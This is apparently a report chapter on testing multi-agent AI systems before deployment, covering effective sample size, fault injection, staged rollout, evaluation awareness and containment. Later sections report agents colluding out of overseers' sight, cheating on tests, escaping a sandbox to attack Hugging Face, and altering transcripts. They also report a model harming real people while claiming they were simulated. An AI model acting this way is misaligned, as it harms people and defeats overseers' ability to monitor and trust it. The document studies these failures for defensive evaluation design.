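The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which agents in the same run are not. They read one another's messages and face the same events, so if one fails, others are more likely to. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run behave identically. With N records in total and m agents in each run, the records carry about as much information as

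N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose a larger simulation has 100 agents per run and ρ is 0.2. Twenty runs produce 2,000 agent records, but 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.2) is only about 96. If none of the agents failed, someone who treated the records as independent would put the upper bound on an agent's failure rate at 0.15%. With 96 it is roughly 3%.

Adding agents to each run provides little more independent evidence. With 1,000 agents per run, the 20 runs would produce 20,000 records, worth about 100 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs to 40, with 100 agents in each, would yield the equivalent of 192. If the agents fail as a group, for example by settling on a wrong answer together, each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Taraz and colleagues had two competing agents in every run, so they treat their agent counts as descriptive, not as independent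 samples.

Runs can also be too similar. Three hundred runs of the same quiet Tuesday give a precise failure rate for quiet Tuesdays but little information about other nights. The hospital would learn more from running 30 different nights ten times each, though it would have to allow for the similarity between runs of the same night. Even after running 70 simulations of their main scenario with open models, Taraz and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply to other workplaces.

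### Causing failures on purpose

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems" because agents respond to a shared history, as in the naming game, and there are too many possible histories to test by hand. Their guide is for organisations that control all the agents involved, as the hospital would.

They recommend simulating the surroundings but using the real agents, with the models, instructions, tools and memory those agents will have in use. Testers also reproduce the messaging system, shared databases, and controls such as access limits and monitoring, and can then vary each part separately.

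Ordinary runs find rare failures slowly, so Reid and colleagues recommend causing problems deliberately. Testers can cut off communication, make a tool fail, withhold information from one agent, give two agents contradictory goals or insert an agent that malfunctions. Suppose the hospital's messaging system fails on 1% of nights, and on 30% of those nights the agents leave a ward short of staff. Outages cause a staffing failure on 0.3% of all nights, so there is a 41% chance that 300 ordinary runs will include no such failure. If testers switch off the messaging system in every run, 20 runs should produce about six.

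Such a test measures the failure rate during an outage. To get the rate for an average night, the hospital has to multiply that result by the frequency of outages, taken from its own records. The test does not cover faults that nobody thought of.

### More realism and more exposure

Since no simulation includes everything, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more realistic conditions or more exposure to real consequences.

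| Stage | What the hospital might do | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invent nurses, requests and emergencies | Nobody, if containment works |
| Sandboxed test | Run the agents on an isolated copy of the real rota system | Nobody, if containment works |
| Pilot | Let the agents arrange swaps on one ward, with a manager approving each | Patients and staff on one ward |
| Full use with monitoring | Extend the system to all wards and watch for old and new failures | Patients and staff everywhere |

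If one stage's results contradict the previous stage's, the hospital should find out why before moving on. Results can also be better in a pilot than in full use, because the manager who approves each swap may correct the agents' mistakes. The hospital should record every correction and count how many of the mistakes would otherwise have caused failures.

Reid and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of validity, which the hospital could check at each stage.

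| Validity | Question | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | Did any run include a flu outbreak? |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict real results? | Did simulated shortages predict those in the pilot? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what matters? | Can a ward have enough nurses but none with the right training? |
| External | Do the results hold elsewhere? | Would the agents cope in the emergency department? |
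| Consequential | What happens if the assessment is wrong? | Will staff stop checking rotas because the tests went well? |

They suggest a safety factor for the gap that remains. The organisation multiplies the simulated failure rate p by a factor n and plans for the result, using a larger n for a simulation it trusts less. After a clean record, p is zero and so is any multiple of it, so the hospital should multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. With 300 clean runs, that bound is about 1%, and a factor of 5 would have the hospital plan for a failure rate of up to 5%. The size of the factor is a judgement, and no factor can make up for a simulation that leaves out the cause of a failure.

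### Agents that recognise a test

More realistic tests also matter because agents can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can bias a result in either direction. An agent may behave better than it would at work if it suspects it is being judged, so the test makes it look safer than it is. It may also take risks if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

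In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given a random pair with one of each, a model would pick out the test 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Among the closed models they compared from three companies, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the score measures how well they can recognise one. It doesn't measure whether they would think of it during a task or act differently if they did.

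Models mention a possible test much less often when they are not asked about it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in less than 5% of cases under every condition. In the UK institute's cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 in 2% of runs raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested, but it identified this purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. These figures come from the models' written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

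Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction. Taraz and colleagues found that some models in the simulated company often recognised the test, but that this did not stop them from deceiving their coworkers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test and acting on that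 recognition are separate abilities.

The error in a simulation result depends on how often agents recognise the test and how much that changes their behaviour. Suppose suspicion causes a model's rate of unsafe actions to fall from 39% to 24%. If the model suspects a test in 6% of runs, the measured rate is 0.06 × 24 + 0.94 × 39, or about 38%, so the bias hardly matters. If it suspects a test in 89% of runs, the measured rate is about 26%, and the true rate of 39% is about one and a half times as high.

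Improvements between versions are hard to interpret when the newer models are also more likely to suspect a test. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far less often, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

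Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a model that says its victims are simulated may be harming real people. In July 2026, during a real evaluation by the UK institute, Mythos 5 attacked real people and justified it by claiming that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation safely, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real. Mythos 5 then usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in every run they observed. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. If an agent falsifies a nurse's qualifications in a simulation, the hospital therefore has reason to stop. Good behaviour from an agent that mentions a test provides little reassurance.

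Testers can remove some of the clues that a scenario is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat in which agents look after a crew. At first, all equipment readings were zero because the machinery had never run, and an agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Agents also took placeholder names as a sign of a test. The researchers corrected such defects, for example by running the machinery for 24 simulated hours before the agents arrived. Afterwards, only three reports in 672 episodes contained any word for simulation, though some agents may still have suspected one without writing about it.

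Testers can find out what makes agents suspect a test by putting ordinary work into the simulated environment, as in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Suspicion during routine work comes from the environment, while suspicion that arises only when the dangerous choice appears comes from the task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) mentions methods that have the model continue from records of real use, which can bring suspicion close to the level in real use. These methods work well for one agent's next reply, but a test of coordination also needs the other participants to respond to that reply, which recorded participants can't do.

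### Containment as part of the design

The table of stages assumes that a simulation can't hurt anyone, but that assumption failed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant each one to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with Redwood Research. It warns that its data were incomplete and that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them.

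Knowing they were in a test did not make the agents behave better. Many were trying to satisfy a scoring rule they wrongly believed was in force. They also had trouble finding an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Testers should therefore check that tasks are solvable, or tell agents how to report unsolvable ones and give them credit for doing so.

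The contact between agents also reduces the effective sample size. A researcher who believed that 1,200 agents had worked separately would count 1,200 independent results. If the agents were one group with a correlation of 0.2, the formula above gives an effective sample size of about five. Tests with many agents therefore need monitoring for unplanned communication even when there is no safety risk, because a test of independent answers or of a restricted topology is invalid if agents can bypass the restriction.

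Traces can become unreliable too. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small ways. If agents can run code, the software that records their actions should keep its log where the agents cannot access it.

The test also differed from ordinary use because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its customers' systems to find out what its models could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the usual instructions and surrounding software could make break-ins to infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. An evaluation without safeguards is still useful because it shows what might happen if they fail, but it needs stronger containment than ordinary use does. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day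 before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes plans for several layers of protection, so that breaking through one is not enough to escape. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

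Official advice now stresses containment as well as testing agents in groups. After its own incident, the UK institute says that evaluators should build environments in which agents could do no harm even if they tried, and use language models to monitor the runs. Reid and colleagues wrote their guide a year earlier, when they thought most risks to organisations came from unreliable agents, and they deliberately said less about deceptive ones. The stages in their guide remain useful, but an organisation now has to show that its containment works before it begins the first stage.

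How much containment a test needs depends mainly on what the agents can do. An agent that can only send text through chat software is much less likely to escape than one that can run code and install programs. The hospital's agents need to read a rota and send messages, so testers can give them a copy of the rota and a messaging system that reaches only simulated nurses. If real nurses take part, they should know which messages come from agents and have a way to stop the run.
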